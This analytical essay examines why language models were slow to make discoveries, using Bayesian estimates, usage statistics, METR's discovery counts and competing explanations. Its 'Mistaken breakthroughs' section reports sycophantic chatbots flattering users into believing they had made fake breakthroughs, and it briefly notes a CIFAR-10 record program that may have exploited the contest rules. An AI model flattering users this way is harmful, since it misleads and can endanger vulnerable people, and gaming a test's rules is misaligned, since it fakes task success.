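If models cannot make discoveries, we are certain to hear of none. If they can, the probability of hearing of none is e^(−λ), where λ is the number of discoveries we would expect to hear of. Somebody who starts with even odds on whether models can make discoveries, and then hears of none, should therefore put the probability that they can at e^(−λ) / (1 + e^(−λ)).

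| λ | Chance of silence if models can | Probability of "can" after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

A lack of cases is strong evidence at λ = 3 but almost worthless at λ = 0.1, because there one would expect to see no cases nine times in ten anyway.

Heavy use raises λ only if it raises N × a, the number of serious attempts. Extra requests for recipes do not change λ. The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which makes a lack of cases seem to prove more than it does. If a model lacks some skill, every attempt that needs that skill will fail, so a million similar requests give much less evidence than a million independent trials.

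### How many people were attempting a discovery?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public data on ChatGPT use. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The team used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic, without any person reading them. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for about 77% of the messages. Tutoring or teaching alone made up 10.2%, programming 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%.

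None of the topics is research. Three per cent of 18 billion messages a week is 540 million requests for calculations. The world has only about 8 million scientists, and each would have had to send about 67 requests a week to account for them all. Most must therefore have come from students and other non-scientists.

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) gives a narrower count, of research-oriented messages on science and mathematics that need at least graduate-level expertise to answer well. These rose from 5.7 million a week to nearly 8.4 million over 2025. If the rise was steady, there were about 7 million a week in July, or roughly one in every 2,600 of all messages.

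Research-level use was probably a larger share of the total at the start of the year, when total use was much lower. Chatterji and colleagues' totals imply about 7.6 billion messages a week around New Year, if growth was steady, and 5.7 million is 0.075% of that. Total use then more than doubled in six months while research-level use grew by perhaps a quarter, so the growth in users added little to the evidence.

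These figures probably miss some scientists. The 2025 study excluded company and university plans, and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. Scientists with unpublished results have a good reason to refuse. The figures also cover only one company's product. Anthropic classed 7.2% of Claude use in 2025 as scientific tasks, up from 6.3%, though that category is much broader than research-level questions. The true number of research-level messages could easily be several times OpenAI's count.

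Newer data show the same pattern. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the three leading uses were still guidance, writing and information, while making and analysing images and other media was growing fastest. The latest edition of OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes the coding agent Codex and probably underrepresents technical work, as the company acknowledges. Anthropic (2026) found that the average Claude conversation also moved to a slightly lower-paid kind of task as use became more varied.

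In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* again reported research-level use at 1.3 million people and 8.4 million messages a week. Both figures match January's, so they may be out of date. If they are current, research-level use did not grow while other use did. Either way, the average is six or seven messages per person per week, which is few for someone working on an open problem.

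Most research-level messages aren't attempts at discovery either. Scientists also use ChatGPT to debug code, clean data and find references. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. OpenAI estimates that in the summer of 2026, tasks that would take a person four hours or more made up just 3.5% of most researchers' requests and nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest users in each field.

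Applying that 3.5% to 5.7 million messages gives an estimate of about 200,000 messages a week about long tasks in early 2025. This is probably too high, because models could do less then and people asked less of them. There are no published figures for the remaining steps, but if one long task in ten concerns an open question and a serious attempt takes ten such messages, that leaves 2,000 attempts a week, or one for about every four million messages. Wyeth wrote "precisely zero" 22 weeks after OpenAI released o1, so people would have made roughly 40,000 serious attempts with reasoning models by then.

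Now suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gave a new and correct result, that somebody recognised one in ten of these, and that one in ten of those reached print with credit to the model. Then

λ = 40,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.4.

Silence would have had a probability of 67%, and "can" would have fallen only from 50% to 40%.

Other numbers are also reasonable, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the last three factors are each three times as large, λ is 10.8 and a lack of cases would be almost impossible. If each is a third as large, λ is about 0.015 and a lack of cases proves almost nothing.

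If these three values of λ are equally likely, the average chance of silence from a capable model is 55%, which gives "can" a probability of 36%. Averaging the values of λ instead, to get 3.7, would wrongly give "can" a probability of about 2%. Uncertainty about λ weakens the absence argument because most of the average chance of silence comes from the cases where λ is small.

### What the silence of early 2025 supported

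FunSearch's cap set had already contradicted "precisely zero", so this calculation was not needed to refute it. In Demski's thread, one participant also described his own work, in which a model wrote programs that solved long-open cases in combinatorial design, the study of arranging objects into balanced groups. He admitted that the solutions felt like low-hanging fruit, and that people trying several methods could probably have found them.

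Somebody else in the thread dismissed FunSearch as a very untypical example because its model only wrote programs for a larger system that produced the result. That description is fair, but excluding such systems narrows the argument. The lack of cases then applies only to people chatting with a model, so it can't support a conclusion about everything a language model can do.

The lack of reported cases did count heavily against the view that models with so much knowledge would make discoveries readily. If one serious attempt in ten had given a new and correct result, with the other factors unchanged, λ would have been 40, and the chance of seeing no reported cases would have been far below one in a trillion. Patel asked about this kind of ability, and he was right that the models of the time didn't have it, at least not in a form that ordinary use brought out.

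The lack of cases was weak evidence against a low success rate. If people made 40,000 attempts and one success in a hundred became visible, then finding no visible successes is equivalent to finding none in 400 fully visible trials. At the usual 95% level, that rules out only success rates above 3/400, or about one in 130.

The lack of cases was better evidence about important results, because specialists quickly check a solution to a famous problem and its finder has good reason to announce it. If half of such successes became public, finding none in the same 40,000 attempts would rule out success rates above about one in 6,700, although fewer people attempt famous problems. The lack of cases was therefore much stronger support for Wyeth's statement that models had done nothing important than for "precisely zero".

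The lack of cases up to February 2025 did not predict what would happen in 2026. "Cannot" could mean that models will never make discoveries or that they can't yet. If "never", "not yet" and "already" each start with a probability of one third, and λ, the expected number of cases, is 3 under "already", then the lack of cases lowers "already" to about 2.4% and raises the other two to 48.8% each. "Never" and "not yet" remain equally likely because no cases would have appeared under either, however long the period up to February 2025 had been.

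Amodei's 2023 answer, that models weren't yet skilled enough, is a version of "not yet". Wyeth's forecast that reinforcement learning would not lead to autonomous discoveries needed a further premise, his theory that models lack some distinct mental function. The 2026 results count against that theory, or at least against its application to mathematics, but they don't change the fact that reported cases were lacking in 2025.

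Using the 2026 results to refute a claim about earlier models would be just as wrong. GPT-6 Astra's proofs don't show that o1 could have found them. To learn what o1 could do, researchers would have to give it the same problems, the same tools and a comparable budget. The nearest evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, which used Gemini models of about o1's generation. Google DeepMind announced its records only three months after Wyeth's post. So researchers in early 2025 lacked a better way of using the models, as well as better models.

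The headline numbers also measured the wrong kind of use, because people had spread their attempts across many problems. In September 2026, the agents OpenAI directed at Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages on that one problem in a few days. That is nearly half as many as all of ChatGPT's users sent each week on research-level science in January 2025. An agent's message isn't equivalent to a person's, but the comparison gives some idea of how thinly the earlier attempts were spread.

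### Counting discoveries instead of anecdotes

A list of credited discoveries leaves out help that nobody mentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts that found stylistic marks of AI use in at least 13.5% of those from 2024, and in up to 40% in some disciplines. He and Bu found that only about 0.1% of papers disclosed AI use. The samples differ, and help with wording deserves less credit than help with an idea, but the gap suggests that p may be very small.

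Total rates of discovery avoid this problem. If models help people discover more, the totals should rise whether or not anyone credits the models. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham, who had also worked on the ChatGPT study, and Nate Rush published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They used public records to collect data over time on software flaws, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They count any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of a known program.

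The sharpest rise was in vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. The table compares all of 2025 with part of 2026.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

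By early August, the US national vulnerability database had recorded as many vulnerabilities as in all of 2025. People credited AI with much of the increase for cURL and OpenSSL, but with 1.3% of the year's total for Microsoft. Either AI had little to do with Microsoft's increase, or most people who found the vulnerabilities didn't mention using it.

Many of the new flaws are minor. Of the 15 flaws that AI found in cURL, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers are known to use rose by 10%, according to the security company VulnCheck, while all reported flaws rose by 45%. Delay may explain some of that difference, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

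A vulnerability is a new and correct finding, but it is rarely a scientific idea. This series is evidence that models can greatly raise the rate of discovery in a field where people can confirm a finding by making the program fail. Companies also spent heavily on the search. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing flaws.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found that progress had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. Authors posted 377 combinatorics preprints in January 2026 and 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Some of the new papers may be worthless. Solutions to Erdős problems also seemed to be coming faster, but Bloom warns that his site records when he changed a problem's status, which can be decades after somebody solved it. Cunningham and Rush used the year of the cited paper instead, and found an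 earlier rise in 2024 that they can't explain.

Lists that mathematicians drew up in advance give cleaner evidence, but they are very short. By August, AI had helped resolve all or part of three problems on such lists: the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list, Green's Problem 44, and half of Green's Problem 100. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, had no AI solutions. People had solved 13 of its 17 resolved problems by 2010.

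Green's list shows how little such numbers can prove. Mathematicians resolved 13 of its problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In the eight months after his December 2025 revision, people and models resolved three more, counting the half-answer. At the old rate, the expected number for that period would be 1.24, and the chance of three or more would be about 13%. This is some evidence of acceleration, but Cunningham and Rush were right to call it weak.

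In August the survey still listed six of the seven Millennium problems as open, with one solution in 26 years. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs followed in the autumn, within three months of each other. At one solution every 26 years, the chance of two or more in a given four-month period is roughly 1 in 12,000. One earlier solution is a poor basis for a rate, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted either proof for its prize, but no plausible correction would make chance a likely explanation. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Smale's list and, grouped with other questions, on David Hilbert's 1900 list. METR's index of notes showed no updated survey by 22 November 2026.

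In the survey's most extreme forecast, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected at least a million proven conjectures by the end of 2026, with 99% of current questions solved. Nothing published by early December comes near that. Even OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts.

### Why algorithm records show no clear change

None of the seven series on algorithms shows a clear acceleration. This is the most surprising result, because algorithms can be scored automatically, which makes them especially well suited to systems like AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover.

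In the nanoGPT competition, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on fixed hardware. Since 2019 the computing power needed has fallen by an estimated factor of 700. Contributors credited AI in five contributions, which supplied a fairly small part of the gain. Progress has been regular since September 2025 after a slow stretch, and Cunningham and Rush think unreported AI help may be one reason.

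A similar contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. Competitors try to train a network to recognise 94% of test pictures as quickly as possible on one graphics chip. An AI system made by the company Hiverge set the latest accepted record, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an outstanding improvement by the contest's history. Another team later claimed 1.828 seconds, but the organisers had not accepted this, and there were doubts about whether the program had exploited the rules.

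Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. A tester plays every development version against the same opponent on the same machine, so the gain comes from the software alone. Contributors have credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

The other four series are the exponent of matrix multiplication, a prize for compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and two records of progress on mixed-integer programming, which covers scheduling and similar problems. Nobody has beaten the compression record since October 2023. Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. The largest batches of improved solutions in the public library of these problems came in late 2019 and early 2020.

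These series differ greatly in how much a lack of improvements proves, and the formula for λ applies to them too. Theorists lowered the matrix exponent six times between 2010 and 2024, so we would expect about 0.3 improvements in eight months. The chance of seeing none is 75%, and it would still be 56% if AI had doubled the rate. Eight months without an improvement is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI has sped up progress in that series. Gurobi had not yet published its 2026 release. Stockfish gives better evidence, because people test every version and a large effect would have shown quickly.

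Cunningham and Rush give other cautions about the whole survey. Agents collected and analysed the data, and the two checked the work but expect that mistakes remain. The records are public, so they leave out anything AI companies discover about training models and keep secret. Results credited to AI may also have depended on expert help that isn't mentioned. Anthropic stressed that Jarred Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, had prompted Claude's first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis with a request to "take a real stab" at it, but readers can learn little from a plain prompt about who chose the problem, trained the model and checked the answer.

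The totals match the anecdotes in mathematics but not in algorithms. AlphaEvolve's records are real, but by August 2026 they had not led to a general speed-up that outsiders could measure. Companies may be hiding the speed-up, or there may be none because a heavily optimised program is harder to improve than a mathematical construction that few people have worked on.

### Mistaken breakthroughs

False claims can raise the count of discoveries, because some people accept them, or lower it, because specialists who have read too many may ignore a real discovery.

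The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left someone convinced of an outlandish belief, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). In one case, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and whom the chatbot compared to Einstein. Another user thought a chatbot's faulty explanation of physics gave them a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

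The usual explanation is sycophancy, a tendency to produce answers that agree with the user. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users often rate agreement highly. This can mislead even a careful person whose only mistake is about how the chatbot behaves. Suppose an amateur thinks the chance that their proof is right is 1 in 1,000. They assume that a chatbot approves 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, so each approval multiplies the odds by nine. After four approvals they should be 87% sure. But if the chatbot in fact approves 90% of correct and wrong proofs alike, its approvals give no evidence that the proof is right.

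The figure of 300 isn't a rate, and it mixes mathematical claims with mystical ones. It probably includes only people whose beliefs became serious enough for somebody to report them. Nobody seems to have published a count of the mistaken breakthroughs people send to journals, preprint servers or individual scientists.

The available figures on reviewers' workload concern claims more competent than the proofs that strangers send by email. Combinatorics preprints doubled in half a year, and there is no sign that the number of referees did too. Feng and colleagues had to grade about 15 of Aletheia's answers for each one that solved the intended Erdős problem, and some of those solutions were rediscoveries. Aletheia is a specialised agent that had already checked its own answers, so the share of successes is surely lower among emailed proofs.

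This lowers r, the chance that somebody recognises a real result. If one unsolicited proof in 1,000 is correct and new, a mathematician who carefully reads 50 a year has about a 5% chance of finding a correct, new one in a given year. Most would sensibly stop reading long before they found one. In early 2025, an amateur with a correct proof from a chatbot would have looked exactly like Allan Brooks to almost every expert.

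## Why did cases come late, and first where answers can be checked?

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had no reputation as mathematicians when they announced a solution to Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. But the solution came with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check, so readers did not have to decide whether to trust them. A year earlier, amateurs could seldom provide such a proof.

One explanation for why discoveries from language models came late is the lack of a quick way to check their ideas. People have also suggested that the models lacked some human faculty, that companies had trained them mainly to imitate, that mistakes piled up in long arguments, and that nobody had seriously tried. Several of these could be true, but they imply different answers about which subjects should have seen discoveries first.

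### Missing faculties

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern answers Patel's question with two differences between people and models. People keep learning, whereas a model's weights normally stop changing when training ends. Gwern compares models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. People also think without being asked, and sometimes have a useful idea about a subject they put aside years ago, while a model runs only when somebody prompts it.

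Gwern proposes to fill the second gap with a background process:

1. A program picks two random facts or concepts from a store.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as a shared mechanism or a research question.
3. A critic, which can be the same model with a different prompt, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can pair them with other items. Engineers might also train the model on them.

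Gwern thinks the loop only needs to compare pairs of ideas, because it can later combine a stored connection between two ideas with a third. But a store of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts give about 500 billion, nearly all useless. Gwern calls the cost of this search a "daydreaming tax" and roughly estimates it at no more than 20 times the cost of ordinary use. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight. Restricting the search to a user's own interests might not help, since the most valuable pairs may be the most distant ones. Gwern therefore expects companies to run such loops themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

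Sean Goedecke, a programmer, tried to build the loop with five models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, he reports that they mostly drew vague connections. Given touch screens and the underground networks of fungi, they might suggest a touch screen that exploits the networked nature of fungi, with no workable design. Even getting random facts from a model was hard, because repeating a prompt kept producing the same few. The loop worked better once he restricted it to mechanisms and gave it a specific problem he knew well. It then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising, though he doesn't report testing them. Giving the loop a problem also removes much of the difference between daydreaming and an ordinary prompt.

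Other attempts provide little evidence about discovery. In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, a programmer called zby claims that DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reinvented Gwern's proposal, but the models had received descriptions of the concepts to combine. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system modelled on dreaming sleep, with separate modules for exploring, evaluating and consolidating ideas. Its tests compare the ideas with ordinary answers to a prompt, which can't show whether any of them is both new and correct.

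Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, tested which components of a similar loop mattered. Three fairly small models, trained only to predict text, each continued a story from one opening sentence for 4,500 tokens. Most of the gain in surprise came from discouraging repetition and inserting a new subject every few hundred tokens. An internal judge and a memory, both of which Gwern's loop needs, added nothing. In some runs, the model that scored the stories counted word-for-word repeats of earlier passages as surprising connections. Ono Filho then tried bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, where a program can score each method. Interruptions produced three to four times as many valid and distinct methods, but the best was no better than before. Ono Filho was not testing Gwern's proposal, and a stronger model might make better use of a judge and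 a memory.

The discoveries of 2026 are stronger evidence against Gwern's explanation than these prototypes are. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote its proof for problem 728 in answer to a prompt, and nothing in the history of the proof suggests that anyone retrained the model along the way. A model can therefore make a discovery without continual learning or unprompted thinking, at least when somebody supplies the question. Agents also have partial substitutes for learning, such as AlphaEvolve's store of programs. Gwern's account may still explain why people chose nearly all the problems, since every published discovery seems to have come from a model responding to a request.

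### Training against checkable answers

The economist Tom Cunningham, who later counted discoveries for METR, attributes the change to how companies train their models in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026). He argues that companies used to train models on people's judgements of which answers were good, and that such a model can share what experts know but will rarely exceed it. One query tells the user roughly what an expert would think, and further queries add little. Companies have since trained models on problems whose answers can be checked. He thinks these models can go beyond what any human rater knows, so it can be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem.

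If this is right, discoveries should begin after such training becomes common, and in subjects where programs can check answers. The dates fit, since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and models wrote the first new proofs for Erdős problems about fifteen months later. But Cunningham offers an argument with examples, not an experiment. AI companies also improved their models in other ways over those months, so the dates alone can't show which change mattered.

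TTT-Discover gives more direct evidence, because it set records by training a model on the scores of its own attempts at a problem. But Liu, Chen and colleagues got comparable results from written lessons without changing any weights, so feedback from a scorer may matter more than the training itself. FunSearch also complicates the case for training, since its model had learned only by imitating code.

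For a clean test, researchers would train two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one on human ratings and the other against checked answers, and give both the same open problems. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Mistakes over many steps

Suppose a discovery takes five steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. It completes all five with probability p⁵, which is about 3% if p is 0.5 and about 33% if p is 0.8. The ratio between these two success rates grows as the number of steps increases.

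| Success at each step | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |

If people make 1,000 attempts at problems that take 20 steps, a model with a 0.5 chance of getting each step right will almost certainly solve none, while a model with a 0.8 chance will solve about 12. Observers would see no solutions for years and then a dozen, and might conclude that the models had suddenly gained a new ability.

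The closest measurements come from METR, which estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length had seemed to double every seven months, but data since 2024 show much faster growth. If the steps in a task were independent, halving the error rate per step would roughly double the length of task a model could complete. But METR measures tasks in hours, not steps, so we can't use its figures to work out how often a model makes a mistake in one step of a proof.

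The assumption of independent steps is often wrong. If a model gets every step right on half of all problems and every step wrong on the rest, its average success rate is still 0.5 per step, but it solves 50% of the problems instead of the 3% that independent steps would give. More attempts at the unsolved problems don't help. Adamczewski and Bloom's results look somewhat like this, since GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 every time but never solved most of the others.

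Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this pattern by comparing an agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

h·e^(−H − A) + (1 − h)·e^(−H),

where h is the share within the robot's reach, and H and A are the efforts of people and robots, each multiplied by how fast they find apples. However large A becomes, the second term stays the same, so running an agent for twice as long doesn't double what it finds. The model predicts a burst of results after each new release, followed by a stall. Tao, whom they quote, expected something similar for the Erdős problems. He compared AI tools to machines that jump higher than any person and clear the lowest walls, and thought that a few more would fall at the next big advance.

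The steps are also not independent because the model can repair a mistake it has detected, which improves its chances. Suppose p, the chance of getting a step right, is 0.5, but a reliable checker examines each step and the model gets three independent tries at it. Its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and its chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 51%, even though the model itself hasn't improved. Lean can reject a faulty step quickly, whereas a chemist may need days to learn that a reaction has failed.

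A second copy of the model is a less reliable checker because it may miss the same errors as the first. In Anthropic's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, about 60 copies of Claude checked one another's work. Anthropic still had mathematicians examine the result and produced a Lean proof of it.

### Too little effort

Tabarrok's quip that nobody had asked the models is at least partly true of hard mathematics. Scientific American notes that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis, because they consider it a waste of time. Jarred Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, risked less by giving the problem to Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, adding little more than encouragement such as "believe in yourself". After a day and a half, Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's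 relevant zeros lie on the line Riemann predicted. The previous proven minimum was 41.6%.

The encouragement may have mattered. GPT-5.2 made little progress on Erdős problems when Barreto and Price told it that the answers were unknown. Anthropic's cryptographers ran into the same problem in July 2026, while using Claude to look for weaknesses in two cryptographic designs. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt in which one of them complained that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Much of the text on famous open problems describes failure, so a model trained to continue such text could plausibly give up early.

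The successes took very different amounts of effort. Google DeepMind's agent solved its nine Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The zeta function result took 31 million output tokens, and the Navier–Stokes proof took about 4,000 times as many. The work on the full Riemann hypothesis lasted six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, hobbyists and undergraduates with public models had produced most of the new Erdős results, so a lack of money can't have delayed those.

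Effort also did little without a strong enough model. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs the same budget, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two, which is too few to rank the systems. Models from early 2025 might still have solved some of the easier problems with the prompts and budgets of late 2026, but nobody seems to have gone back to check.

### Slow checking and undisclosed results

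A correct idea becomes a known discovery only after somebody confirms it. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI systems in experimental science still have to wait for people or robots to mix reagents and grow cells, then deal with noisy data. In mathematics, an "experiment" is a calculation, which is cheap and fast.

Lean also reduces the need for expert readers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof a day after Alpöge released it, although the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times. Without such a check, experts have to choose what to read, and they do so partly by reputation. Fortune observes that a model, unlike a colleague, loses no reputation by announcing a wrong proof. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now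 post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will read.

Even confirmed results may stay hidden, because some users don't credit the model and companies have a reason to keep certain findings secret. Cunningham argues that new knowledge is worth far more to a sole owner, so a company may use a discovery itself or license it to partners. In January 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, mentioned licensing and intellectual property agreements as future sources of income.

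Companies also limit what outsiders can discover with public models. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Anthropic as saying it made Claude Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, at first without telling users when this happened.

Secrecy is a weak explanation for the lack of early cases in mathematics, because a famous proof advertises the model and has little value as a trade secret. Alpöge held back the Riemann proof for only a few days, during which he said there was "a constraint to respect" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

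### Mathematics, algorithms and laboratory science

An adequate account has to explain why mathematics came first, why public records for algorithms show no clear speed-up, and why laboratory results are fewer and less certain.

| Explanation | Mathematics first | No clear speed-up in algorithms | Few laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing faculties | No | No | No |
| Training against checkable answers | Yes | No | Yes |
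| Mistakes over many steps | Yes, where Lean catches them | No | Yes, because retries are slow |
| Too little effort | Partly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Slow checking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undisclosed results | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Agents' limited reach | Partly | Yes | Unclear |

If language models lacked some faculty needed for discovery, that could explain why cases came late in every subject, but not why they came sooner in some subjects than in others. Training and quick checking could each explain the early results in mathematics. We can't tell the two explanations apart from those results, because the same kind of program can train a model and later confirm its discovery. Many of the results are also what we would expect from a system that makes many guesses and has a good checker. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts them into counterexamples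 and new uses of known techniques, and a counterexample can be very hard to find but easy to confirm.

Separating the effects of training and checking requires a subject where people can confirm an answer quickly but companies have done little training. The 1808 sketchbook may be such a case, because a diary settled the question and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained its model to attribute anonymous drawings. The case slightly favours checking as the explanation, but OpenAI may well have trained the model to search through documents.

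Algorithms are the hardest case to explain, since programs can score them automatically and companies train models heavily on code. Cunningham and Shetty's model offers a possible explanation. If people have already found 90% of the possible improvements to a program, among easy and hard ones alike, and an agent can reach 40% of all possible improvements, the agent can add at most 4 of the remaining 10 percentage points.

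The nanoGPT competition fits this. People contributed a new training method, Muon, which cut training time by 21%, while two of the AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9% with standard programming tricks. Karpathy had more success when he had an agent work on his own small language model, which fewer people had tuned. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together shortened training by roughly 11%.

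Secrecy could also make the public records look flat. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to make text generation more than 15% more efficient, a gain that wouldn't appear in any of METR's seven series. But companies have little reason to hide improvements to the chess program Stockfish, and its progress hasn't sped up either. The remaining explanations are limited reach and a lack of effort. Perhaps nobody has spent much on improving a chess program with AI. Cunningham and Rush list spending, difficulty for the models, disclosure and data quality among the possible causes of the differences between fields, but they haven't yet tested them against one another.

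Slow checking is part of the explanation in laboratory science, because a medicine that a model suggested in autumn 2026 could not have completed patient trials by December. Missing data may be another part. Cunningham argues that once a model has gathered all the documented facts on a question, more thinking helps only if the subject has a simple underlying structure, and that otherwise somebody has to collect new facts.

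Automated laboratories such as Maria's should help show how much of the delay comes from checking. If models already propose many good but untested ideas, confirmed discoveries should become much more common as robots run more experiments. If most of the ideas are bad, most of the additional tests will fail.
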